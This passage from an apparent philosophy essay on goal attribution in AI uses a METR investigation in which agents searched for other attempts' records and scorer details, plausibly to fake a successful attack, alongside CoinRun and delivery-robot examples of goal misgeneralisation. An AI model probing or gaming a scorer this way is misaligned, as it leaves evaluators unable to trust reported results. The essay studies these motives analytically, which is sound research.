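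The information the agents already had is better evidence of their motive. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful attack. The agents had worked out how to compute the flags but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible. Such an agent has little use for an answer but a strong reason to find out what the scorer checks. Still, records of other attempts might show it how to make a false success look genuine, so wanting the records is compatible with either motive.

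An adaptation test would change what the search could achieve:

| Change | If the agent wants to understand the scorer | If the agent wants answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give it the scorer's code but no solutions | It probably stops searching | It probably keeps searching |
| Give it a valid solution but not the scorer's code | It probably keeps searching | It probably stops searching |

Perhaps an agent would stop in both cases, because either gift would let it pass. That would suggest that it wanted to pass, and that understanding the scorer and finding answers were both means to this. We could test this by convincing an agent that only the flag counts and seeing whether it submits the flag and stops. METR reports that OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that worried the agents, so their flags would have been accepted. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass and how the scorer really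 worked would have predicted that they would submit the flags. To predict what they did, that person would also have needed to know about the agents' false belief.

Other motives complicate the choice further. The AI tools tagged 44 of the 100 agents as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help other agents, and some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing. If an agent sometimes acts to help others, we can't predict everything it does just from knowing that it wants to pass.

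METR could not run these tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need, among other things, to be able to run each model involved under similar conditions, read complete transcripts, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Rerunning a model shows what it would do in different circumstances, and changing its training data may also show why it came to behave that way.

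### Internal state plus environment

A narrow theorist can object that we don't need goals with wide content to make these predictions, because we can predict what a network does at least as well from its internal state and a description of its surroundings. For example, we might find that a CoinRun system has an internal state that makes it approach round yellow shapes. Since coins in this game are round and yellow, we can predict that it will go to the coin. We can also predict that it will go to a round yellow button, which we would get wrong if we assumed that it wants the coin.

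This reply is stronger for artificial networks than for people. Anyone who has a network's weights can run a copy on the same inputs, with the same random choices, and see exactly what it will do, which nobody can do with Oscar. But an agent's actions affect its later inputs, so predicting a long episode requires simulating the surroundings too, including other agents that respond to it. Each run also gives the result for only one set of circumstances, and someone describing what many runs have in common might well say that the system goes for the coin.

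Yablo's main answer, from his unity model, is that a wide state can group together internal states that have nothing else in common. Suppose a company uses three delivery robots, each with a separately trained network. One finds the depot by its sign, another by a radio beacon, and another by going to a stored position on a map. All three have taken every parcel to the depot so far, so the company attributes to each the goal of getting parcels there. This is how they would do under four conditions:

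| Condition | Sign robot | Radio robot | Map robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as usual | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
| Someone paints over the sign | Gets lost | Arrives | Arrives |
| The beacon fails | Arrives | Gets lost | Arrives |
| The depot moves, with its sign and beacon | Arrives | Arrives | Goes to the old site |

Using the goal to predict that each robot will always arrive gives the right result in 9 of the 12 cases. Predictions based on both internal states and surroundings are right in all 12, but someone has to study each robot's network separately, and study another when the company buys a fourth robot. If there is reason to think that the new robot has the goal, the company can immediately predict that it will usually arrive.

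The narrow theorist could look for one internal description that fits all three. "It moves toward whatever it recognizes as the depot" fits, but it mentions the depot, which is outside the robot. Without the depot, the description becomes "it moves toward something it recognizes", which is true of many robots that never go near the depot.

The advantage of predicting from a goal depends on how much the systems differ internally. About 95% of the agents in METR's investigation were instances of the same model. They had the same weights, but their activations differed because they had seen different things. A good description of that model's internal states might have covered nearly all of them. The argument from unity is more useful for comparing models from different developers, or successive retrained versions of one model.

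It also assumes that the systems share a goal. When the depot moves, the map robot leaves its parcel at an empty site. If it then looks for the depot, it may have had the same goal as the others and a false belief about where to go. But if it keeps going to the old site even after someone tells it about the move in a way it can use, the company has probably been wrong about its goal from the start, as with the system that heads for the wall when the coin is gone.
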